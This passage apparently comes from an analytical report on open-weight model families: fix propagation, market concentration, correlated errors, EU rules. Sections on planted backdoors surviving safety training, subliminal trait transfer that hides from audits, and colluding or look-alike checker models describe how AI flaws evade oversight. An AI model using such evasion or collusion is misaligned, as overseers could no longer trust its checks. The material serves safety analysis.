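The result also depends on how the family grows and how large it already is. If daily additions rose in proportion to the family's size instead of staying at 195, the fix would cover 37 percent after a year and half after about 18 months. With the 300,000 derivatives that Alibaba reported to Fortune and 195 new ones a day, coverage after a year falls to 19 percent. If Alibaba's count also includes twice as many new derivatives, coverage stays at about a third.

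Coverage of the derivatives that people actually use could rise much faster. Most models on the hub have very few downloads, and their makers probably abandoned many soon after uploading them. If new derivatives replaced half of those in use every six months, then a year after the fix, 75 percent of those in use would be newer than the fix. No one seems to have measured how long derivatives stay in use, and the average may not reflect the cases that matter most, since a hospital may keep a validated model for years even if hobbyists replace their chatbots every month.

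If a safety measure is in a new base model at release, every derivative of that model starts with it. The developer then only has to wait for people to move from older models. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 to 69 percent in about two years, so a large shift can happen in roughly the time a late fix would take to cover half of the existing family.

### Protecting the most connected models

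Research on epidemics seems to offer a more hopeful result. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied an infection that spreads along the links of a network. An infected individual can pass it to any neighbour, then recovers and can catch it again. Let β be the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery, and k the number of links that an individual has. In a network with very unequal numbers of links, the infection persists if

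$$\beta > \frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over everyone in the network. The average of k² is very sensitive to the best-connected individuals, or hubs. In a power-law network with an exponent between 2 and 3, it keeps growing as the network grows, so in a large enough network even a weakly infectious disease can persist.

Vaccinating a random fraction of the population reduces β by the same fraction, which helps little when the threshold is close to zero. For a network of a million individuals grown by preferential attachment, with an average of six links each and β = 0.25, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formulas imply that random vaccination would have to cover about 81 percent of the population to end the epidemic. In their simulations of such networks, vaccinating the best-connected individuals first ended the epidemic once about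 16 percent of the population was vaccinated. In a network where everyone had a similar number of links, ending the epidemic took about 38 percent, regardless of who was vaccinated.

Making a few popular base models safe would not necessarily make the whole ecosystem safe, because flaws in weights don't spread like this infection. A flaw passes from parent to child once, when somebody makes the child. It can't pass from the child back to the parent or to a sibling, and a child never recovers and catches it again. Without repeated infections, there is no threshold below which the flaw dies out. Protecting Qwen's models doesn't protect Llama's derivatives or the models already derived from Qwen's. A protected model's descendants can also pick up a flaw from an unprotected parent through a merge, or develop a new one during fine-tuning.

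An epidemic model without recovery fits base models somewhat better. *Immunization of Susceptible-Infected Model on Scale-Free networks* describes an infection that nobody recovers from, and finds that protecting only the best-connected 0.1 percent markedly slows its spread. Such protection works much less well in *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*, where a hub passes on the infection no faster than anyone else. That restriction makes sense for people, who can meet only so many others in a day, but not for base models, which ten thousand developers can download at once.

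The value of choosing targets well carries over to base models. A measure included from the start in the 52 base models that dominate Bhandari and colleagues' data would have reached 80 percent of fine-tunes, before accounting for losses in retention, while the same measure in 52 base models chosen at random would have reached about 1.3 percent on average. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that checking the code of just 300 npm packages would halve the number of unchecked packages that an average installation relies on. In both cases the benefit is additive. Each extra base model contributes its own descendants, and there is no point at which the remaining models become safe automatically.

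Upstream measures also depend on choosing the right targets in advance. A list of the previous year's most popular parent models, drawn up in early 2024, would have missed much of Qwen's rise. Persuading the few developers likely to produce the next popular model is easier than guessing which checkpoint it will be.

### Would fine-tuners choose a less safe model?

The family's share is fixed in the reach formula, but people can respond to a safety measure by choosing another parent. If the measure makes a model less useful, s may fall as R rises. For example, a strict measure with retention of 0.8 reaches more derivatives than a mild one with retention of 0.4 only if it reduces the family's share by less than half.

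Preferential attachment could make the loss larger. In the formula for popularity, fitness and ageing, a base model with fitness 8 ends with 2,980 fine-tunes and one with fitness 7 ends with 1,096. Lowering fitness by one-eighth therefore reduces the model's descendants by 63 percent, compared with one-eighth if there were no preferential attachment, because each developer who leaves also makes the model less attractive to later ones.

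A safety measure can make the world safer even if it drives some users to a rival model. Suppose that fine-tunes of the protected model comply with 30 percent of harmful requests, and would comply with 60 percent without the measure. If the rival's fine-tunes also comply with 60 percent, the measure can't raise average compliance, however many users leave. If the rival's fine-tunes comply with 80 percent, the measure raises the average once more than 60 percent of users have left. A developer who cares about overall safety therefore needs to know where users would go as well as how many would leave.

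Some evidence supports the worry. Developers do switch parent models, and even a small lead in performance may attract many of them. Tice and colleagues added examples of good AI behaviour in pretraining, which lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. A drop of that size might be enough for a model to lose first place when several models have similar scores.

But other measures seem to have little downside for users. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability after filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons. OpenAI also filtered some material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models, and gpt-oss-20b still led Lambert and Brand's list of models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, with 68.3 million downloads. OpenAI's reputation may explain much of that, and most people who downloaded the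 model probably never fine-tuned it, but the downloads do show that a filtered model can become popular.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a safety measure on a base model's share of derivatives. A developer could release the same model with and without the measure on the same day and count the derivatives of each, but this would make the unprotected version available to anyone. A safer test would compare two versions that differ only in a minor safety behavior, such as how often they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

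The effect probably depends on whom the measure inconveniences. Commey's model separates the deterrence of casual misuse from the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate users, and assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards. A base model that lacks knowledge about biological weapons causes no friction for someone making a billing assistant, though it might for a virologist, while one that often refuses harmless requests annoys nearly everyone.

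People who dislike a model's refusals can also start from the pretrained-only version or from a derivative whose maker has already removed the refusals, which is easier than changing families. The family's share then stays the same while u falls, so a developer who watched only the total number of derivatives would not notice the loss. Filtering the pretraining data affects both of these starting points, so people who want to avoid its effects would need an older release or another developer's model.

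## When does a shared ancestor become a single point of failure?

A base model is a single point of failure if one flaw in it can simultaneously affect most of the AI systems people rely on. Concentration doesn't change how many derivatives have a flaw on average, but it makes very large failures more likely. The increase is smaller if separately trained base models tend to have the same flaws anyway, and the evidence suggests they often do.

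### The average and the spread

Suppose each base model has a certain flaw with probability p, independently of the others, and every derivative inherits it. Let s_i be the share of derivatives that descend from base model i, and let X_i be 1 if that base model has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The affected share of all derivatives is

$$A = \sum_i s_i X_i$$

Each X_i has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the shares add up to 1, so

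$$E[A] = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Var}(A) = p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2 = p(1-p)\times \text{HHI}$$

The average depends only on p, while the variance is proportional to the concentration index. The table compares two markets with p = 0.05. The first resembles the split of new derivatives in February 2026, with Qwen at 69 percent, Meta at 11, Google at about 10, and everyone else treated as one supplier.

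| | Shares of 69, 11, 10 and 10% | Ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Average share affected | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 15.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Chance that at least one base model has the flaw | 18.5% | 40% |
| Chance that over half of derivatives are affected | 5% | about 3 in a million |

In the concentrated market, a flaw in the largest base model affects over half of derivatives. In the diverse market, which has ten equal suppliers, at least six would need to have the flaw at once to affect that many. The diverse market has at least one flawed model more than twice as often, but its failures are nearly always small.

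Which market is safer depends on how harm grows with the number of affected systems. If twice as many flawed derivatives do twice the damage, concentration makes no difference. But damage can grow faster than that, for example when a hospital can't switch to another system because the others have failed too.

These figures count all of Qwen's models as one base, which is reasonable for a flaw in shared training data but not for tampering with a single checkpoint. They also hold only if fine-tuning never removes the flaw. If only a fraction r of a flawed base's derivatives keep the flaw, the average falls to rp and the variance to about r² times its former value.

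### When base models share flaws

Base models are not independent, because their developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. If the correlation between any two base models' flaws is ρ, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(A) = p(1-p)\,[\text{HHI} + \rho(1-\text{HHI})]$$

The extra term comes from pairs of different base models, and the products of their shares sum to 1 − HHI. Adding suppliers can push the HHI toward zero, but the variance can't fall below ρp(1 − p).

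A rough value of ρ comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open-weight models on whether statements were true or false. The study read each model's judgment from its internal signals. Errors correlated at 0.26 or 0.35 between models from different series, depending on the method used to read the signals.

At ρ = 0.26, even an unlimited number of equally popular base models would be no better than four independent ones. The concentrated market would have 1.9 times the variance of the market with ten equal suppliers, compared with 5.1 times if flaws were independent.

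Correlation changes the chance of a majority failure even more. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated events, the chance that at least six of ten equal base models have the flaw rises from 3 in a million to about 1.5 percent. In the concentrated market, the chance stays at 5 percent because it still depends only on the largest base model. Concentration therefore makes a majority failure about three times as likely, compared with 18,000 times if flaws were independent.

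This calculation best fits flaws such as treating a particular false statement as true, since that is what Gorbett and colleagues measured. The correlation could be very different for serious safety faults. Two developers could easily make the same questionable decision about what a model should refuse, but they are much less likely to make the same rare mistake when converting a file.

### The monoculture argument

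Worries about monoculture began with farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that relying on one algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. Several firms hiring from the same group of applicants might end up with worse employees overall if they all use the same algorithm, even if it judges applicants better than any one firm's staff, because they would all overlook the same good people.

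*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems with shared components tend to fail the same individuals. Its tests supported this for shared training data, which reliably made outcomes more uniform. The results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted them. Models with a common ancestor may therefore be very similar or fairly different.

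*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter. When the firms picked their models at random from a set of 20 models, about 20 percent got no interview, far fewer than with one shared model but still far more than with random ranking.

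Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If all the firms rank applicants in the same order, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so the same number of people find work. Kim and colleagues' own simulation of a full job market supports part of this objection, since applicants got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of hiring.

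The reply doesn't apply to most safety flaws. Employers with 90 jobs to fill will hire 90 people whichever algorithm they use, but nothing limits how many chatbots can give the same dangerous medical advice.

### Do unrelated models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, versus 12.7 percent expected if they guessed at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and fewer options per question, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

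Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy, because two very good models will agree often simply by being right. It is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracy would. For example, two independent models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right would agree a third of the time. If they actually agree 60 percent of the time, κ_p is 0.4. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in every option.

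Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. If the trend continues, several capable base models will provide less protection than they appear to.

Part of this similarity may come from differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models each get 90 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones right, with independent errors. Each model scores 50 percent overall. They will be both right or both wrong 82 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent we would expect from their overall scores alone.

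*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data of this kind, allowing for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

They also found a problem with their correction. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated any question that all of the models got wrong as a hard one. The similarity reappeared once they added models from other developers. A correction for difficulty can therefore hide monoculture if all the compared models are alike.

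For someone worried about many systems failing at once, a shared failure is just as bad whether it comes from a hard question or a common base model, but the cause affects the remedy. Spreading derivatives over more base models will help if the mistake comes from one developer's training data, but not if the question is hard for every current model.

### How much does common ancestry add?

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that common origins account for roughly a third of the above-chance agreement on wrong answers among related models. For an average pair of models from different companies with different architectures, this rate of agreement was 39.8 percent. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6, for a total of 54 percent. That is 41 points above chance, and pairs with neither connection were already 27 points above it.

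However, a shared architecture is only a rough proxy for a shared base model, because two developers can use the same design and train separate weights. Inheriting weights can have a much larger effect. Meta built its 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average pair in that dataset. This overlap is probably close to the maximum, because Meta left the language weights unchanged when it added image input. Fine-tuning that changes those weights should reduce the overlap.

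Jo and colleagues found some evidence that origin has an effect. In Hugging Face data, two clusters of language models remained even under a more flexible statistical model, and neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects could explain them. The clusters matched the models' developers and families more closely.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that errors in models that handle both images and text have a correlation of 0.67 within a series and 0.53 across series. Gorbett and colleagues report 0.36 and 0.26 for the same comparison. These studies group models by brand, and one brand usually includes several separately pretrained models, so both gaps probably understate the effect of sharing a checkpoint.

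Common ancestry therefore matters most for flaws specific to one base model, such as a corrupted checkpoint or an unusual gap in its refusals, and less for mistakes that nearly every current language model makes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Weights carry traits only from parent to child. But developers often train one model on text written by another, so traits can also pass between siblings. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

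*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any reply containing anything but numbers. The experimenter fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining lists and asks it to name its favourite animal. The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues saw this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but generally only when teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

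A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why a shared base would matter. Suppose the student starts with the base model's weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change δ. For a given input, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

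$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\,\delta) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including number lists, never moves the student away from the teacher's change. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two models need a common starting point, because the student must have the same internal structures linking a preference to a pattern of numbers.

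Nief and colleagues later found that the effect depends heavily on the training settings, which complicates this account. In one test, the untrained Qwen model named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time. After the student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the rate was 50.4 percent with the system prompt used in training but only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

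In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find it when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found that teacher and student don't have to share a base. The table shows some of their results for students trained on number lists. A run counts as successful if the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every comparable control's.

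| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

In these runs, traits spread much more readily when the teacher and student shared a base model, but a shared base wasn't necessary. It also made no consistent difference when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a method developers increasingly use in post-training. Using a teacher from another family can therefore make a trait less likely to spread, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

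Traits can also last through several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated, another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6 percent, and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. With the system prompt removed, the tenth generation never mentioned them either, although its internal signals were still shifted in the teachers' direction. An auditor who tested the model only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

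Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the first model's numbers mostly passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical. Most of the experiments also used harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. The experiments show one way flaws could spread within a family, but not how often serious flaws do spread this way.

### Planted flaws

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a flaw, which can persist in models that others derive from it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden harmful behaviours and found that several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have shown planted behaviours passing from teacher to student models through unrelated data.

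Deliberate attacks change the earlier calculation because an attacker doesn't choose a base model at random. Suppose an attacker can try to corrupt one base model, succeeds 5 percent of the time, and targets the most popular, which is the obvious choice. On average, the attack affects 3.5 percent of derivatives with the concentrated shares, compared with 0.5 percent with ten equal shares. Concentration then raises the average damage as well as the variance, unless the leading developer is much harder to attack.

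Faults in the files around the weights can also spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a public model stored in an unsafe file format. Users had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to a safer format. This single case shows how a known flaw can remain in derivatives after a fix is available.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can pass on exploitable weaknesses. A hub might therefore list ten separately trained models whose weaknesses all come from the same larger model, and counting model names may not reveal that shared risk.

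### When relatives check one another

Companies increasingly use several AI agents together, with one checking another's work. If both descend from the same base model, the checker may approve the mistakes it would have made itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents sharing a base model can fail on the same input and produce a mistaken consensus that looks reliable.

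Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false statement. If they do so with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false statements. Two independent models would both accept 4 percent of them, and two identical models would both accept 20 percent. With the measured correlation of 0.36 within a series, the share both accept is 9.8 percent, and with 0.26 across series it is 8.2 percent. Using a checker from a different series therefore helps only slightly, while one from the same series that makes half as many errors would reduce the share to 6.3 percent.

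The measurements were just as discouraging about pairing models from different series. With one way of reading the models' judgments, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 percent of false statements when they came from the same series and 8.9 percent when they came from different series. With the other, pairs from different series did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for pairs from the same series.

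*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, so using Gemma as the auditor did not reduce shared mistakes. Someone choosing a checker should measure how its errors overlap with the first model's instead of relying on the developer's name. Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint are still a poor choice, because they can inherit the same flaws, which neither would detect.

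Judges can also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as right but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer who uses such a judge to check whether a derivative is safe might therefore pass it too easily if it is closely related to the judge.

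Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, both have accepted a false one. But if both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

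Interaction can also create failures that no agent would cause alone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines AI agents trading in financial markets. When the agents received misleading information, their synchronised mistakes raised a measure of market error to between five and seven times its level with random noise alone. Capability predicted which agents would make the same mistakes, but sharing a provider didn't. Two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

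*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion, or undesirable cooperation between agents, as a distinct type of failure. A checker that colludes can recognise a problem and let it through anyway, so making it more accurate doesn't help. Common ancestry might make collusion easier, since each agent could predict what a near-copy of itself would do. This is plausible, but the evidence on correlated errors doesn't test it, because models can make the same mistakes without cooperating.

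### Can scrutiny make up for concentration?

A shared base model also has an advantage, because more people examine it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when every decision comes from one algorithm, discrimination and other faults may be easier to trace and remove. With many algorithms, bad outcomes can arise from complicated interactions between them. If the same is true of base models, concentration could lower p.

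The table shows how far p would have to fall in the concentrated market to match ten equal suppliers whose base models each have a 5 percent chance of the flaw.

| What has to match | Required p if flaws are independent | Required p if the correlation is 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share affected | 5% | 5% |
| Variance | 0.94% | 2.6% |
| Chance that over half of derivatives are affected | about 0.0003% | about 1.5% |

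If flaws are independent, scrutiny has to cut p by more than four-fifths to offset the larger variance. If only the leading base model gets the extra attention, its p has to fall further, to about 0.7 percent. Matching the tiny chance of a majority failure is practically impossible. If flaws are correlated, halving p is nearly enough to match the variance, and cutting it by about 70 percent matches the chance of a majority failure. The argument for scrutiny is therefore strongest when diversity offers little protection.

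Whether scrutiny can achieve such reductions depends on the flaw. Suppose each of the 2,974 developers who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a fault. The chance that they all miss it is

$$0.999^{2974} \approx 0.05$$

Thousands of users are good at finding faults that turn up in ordinary work, such as a model that often gets dates wrong. They are much less likely to find a planted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If about 3,000 users each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, there is a 97 percent chance that they all miss it. Users who run similar tests will also tend to miss the same things.

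Finding a flaw before release lowers p for every derivative, but most outside developers can examine a model only after its weights are public, when others may already have built on it.

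## Who in the chain should be responsible for safety?

Base developers and the companies that deploy derivatives should share most of the responsibility. Only base developers can change what a model learns in pretraining, and only deployers see how people use the finished system. The EU's rules leave a gap between the two because they exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model and require little of the developers of most small open base models.

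### Five places to act

The table uses Qwen, Unsloth and Hugging Face as examples of a base developer, a repackager and a hub.

| Who | What it can see | What it can change | Systems it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its training data and its own tests, but few later uses | Pretraining data, refusals, licence | 151,448 recorded derivatives for Qwen, though a fix helps mainly future ones |
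| Repackager | The files it converts | Precision, file format, default settings, which versions it offers | Probably 58,000 to 82,500 derivatives for Unsloth |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and usually the intended use | All later training of its model | Usually one model and any descendants |
| Hub | Uploads, stated parents, download counts | Rankings, labels, upload rules, removal | Over 3 million public models |
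| Deployer | Real users and real failures | Instructions, filters, choice of model, withdrawal | One service, sometimes with millions of users |

The range for Unsloth is an estimate. In the ranking that Constellation Research quotes, Unsloth is just below Google and, if the ranking combines Meta's accounts, above Meta's total of about 58,000.

Unsloth can influence which version of a model people build on, though it can't filter the pretraining data. If it replaced its copy of a faulty model with the corrected version, developers who start from Unsloth's copies would get the fix even if they never heard about it. Unsloth also makes training software and controls its default settings. Mixing safety examples into the training data can undo some of the damage from fine-tuning, but few hobbyists will look for them. The software could add them automatically unless the user declined. Someone who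 wanted a model without refusals would decline, so this would mainly prevent accidental damage.

Hubs have more power than simple download sites. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on personal computers and underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so Hugging Face now hosts the models and employs the main developers of the software that converts and loads them. Lee and colleagues see this as a worrying concentration of control. The concentration also makes the hub a convenient place for safety checks, and they cite Gorwa and Veale's earlier proposal that hubs could serve as access points for regulators, with outside help on the analysis.

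Basic safety testing at a hub looks feasible. People add about 195 Qwen derivatives a day, and sending each one Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests would produce about 64,000 answers daily, which other software could grade. The hub could show the result on the model's page. The test would make no sense for a spam filter or an image generator, and uploaders could avoid it by moving to another site. A hub also can't tell from a low refusal rate whether a model is meant for crime or for research on crime, so labeling a model is easier to justify than removing it.

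### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule that applies only to fine-tuners could make their products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between a base developer and a fine-tuner:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both players.
2. The players agree how to split the revenue, with a share δ going to the developer.
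3. The developer builds a model with safety β₀.
4. The fine-tuner raises the safety to β₁ and sells the product.

Either player can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level and costs rise with the square of each player's contribution. The profits of the developer (G, for "generalist") and the fine-tuner (D, for "domain specialist") are

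$$U_G = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

If the players split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, the point at which a little more would cost that player as much as it earned them. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each player makes 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the fine-tuner to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing and leave the fine-tuner to meet the minimum alone. The fine-tuner would still take part, because it would spend 0.2401 to reach the minimum and receive 0.245, a tiny profit. The developer would receive 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earns without the requirement, so it adds nothing and safety falls to 0.49.

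The table applies the same formulas to other rules, with revenue still split equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
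| Developer must reach 0.5 and fine-tuner 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety here, by a quarter in the worst case. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring the rule. Above 0.5, safety rises, even though the rule covers only the fine-tuner.

Regulating both players can leave both better off, as the last row shows. They couldn't reach that result through an informal promise. Once the developer had added 0.5, the fine-tuner would make 0.25 if it kept its promise, but 0.3125 if it added only 0.25. The developer would foresee this and invest less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

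For any revenue split that gives both players a share, there is provably a minimum safety requirement, just below the unregulated level, that backfires. In simulations with performance as a second attribute, when the rule applied only to fine-tuners, developers consistently invested only in performance and left safety to the fine-tuner.

### Do the assumptions fit open models?

The result depends on the developer sharing in the fine-tuner's revenue. Most people who fine-tune an open model pay its developer nothing. Companies such as Alibaba may earn something indirectly by selling cloud services, which would correspond to a small δ. If δ is 0.1 in the example, safety can fall by at most 5 percent rather than 25. The danger is greater for paid fine-tuning of closed models, where the developer takes a share.

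In the game, the two players' safety work is also interchangeable. A real fine-tuner can add refusals, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge the model learned in pretraining. If a rule required something only the developer could provide, the developer would have to supply it or lose the fine-tuner's business. Rules that require the longest-lasting measures are therefore less likely to backfire.

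In the game, fine-tuning never reduces safety, but experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. The game also has only one developer, so a fine-tuner can't punish neglect by choosing another base model. Finally, everyone in the game obeys the rule. In practice, inspectors could hardly check hundreds of thousands of uploads, many from anonymous hobbyists, and a developer who expected fine-tuners to ignore the rule would have less reason to cut its own spending.

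The paper has no data on real companies, so it can't show how often backfiring happens. It does identify a plausible mistake, which is to set an easy requirement for fine-tuners and assume that base developers will carry on as before.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider, usually its developer, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

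The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can add a smaller model to this group if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

Open models below that level, such as Qwen2.5-7B, are exempt from most of the documentation duties. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with about 8 × 10²³ operations and has a permissive licence. Qwen must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous. Because the model came out before August 2025, those duties don't apply until August 2027. Qwen2.5-72B, at roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, is also below the systemic-risk level, so the safety duties don't apply to any Qwen2.5 model unless the Commission designates it.

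The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

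New providers have to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties. The European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as its provider. A repackager that converts files without much further training stays below the limit. Under these rules, then, neither Hugging Face nor Unsloth has a provider's duties for the models it passes on.

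### How many derivatives would the rule cover?

Almost no fine-tuning would reach a threshold of one third of the base model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, a third would be enough to train on about 6 trillion more tokens, and the 728 million tokens that Tice and colleagues used for fine-tuning are about 0.01 percent of that. Even the Allen Institute's post-training of its own models would fall short. It used under 2 percent of the base model's GPU-hours for the small assistant and about 8 percent for the large reasoning model.

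Compressed copies and merges, which make up about a fifth of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues classified, involve little or no training. Nobody appears to have counted the derivatives above the limit, but a company would need to continue pretraining on a huge scale to reach it. The European Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit and said the rule was mainly meant for the future.

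There are good reasons for a high limit, which spares hobbyists and small companies from legal work and leaves regulators with a manageable list. The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the general-purpose threshold and another 126 that might be. By comparison, developers add about that many Qwen derivatives every day or two.

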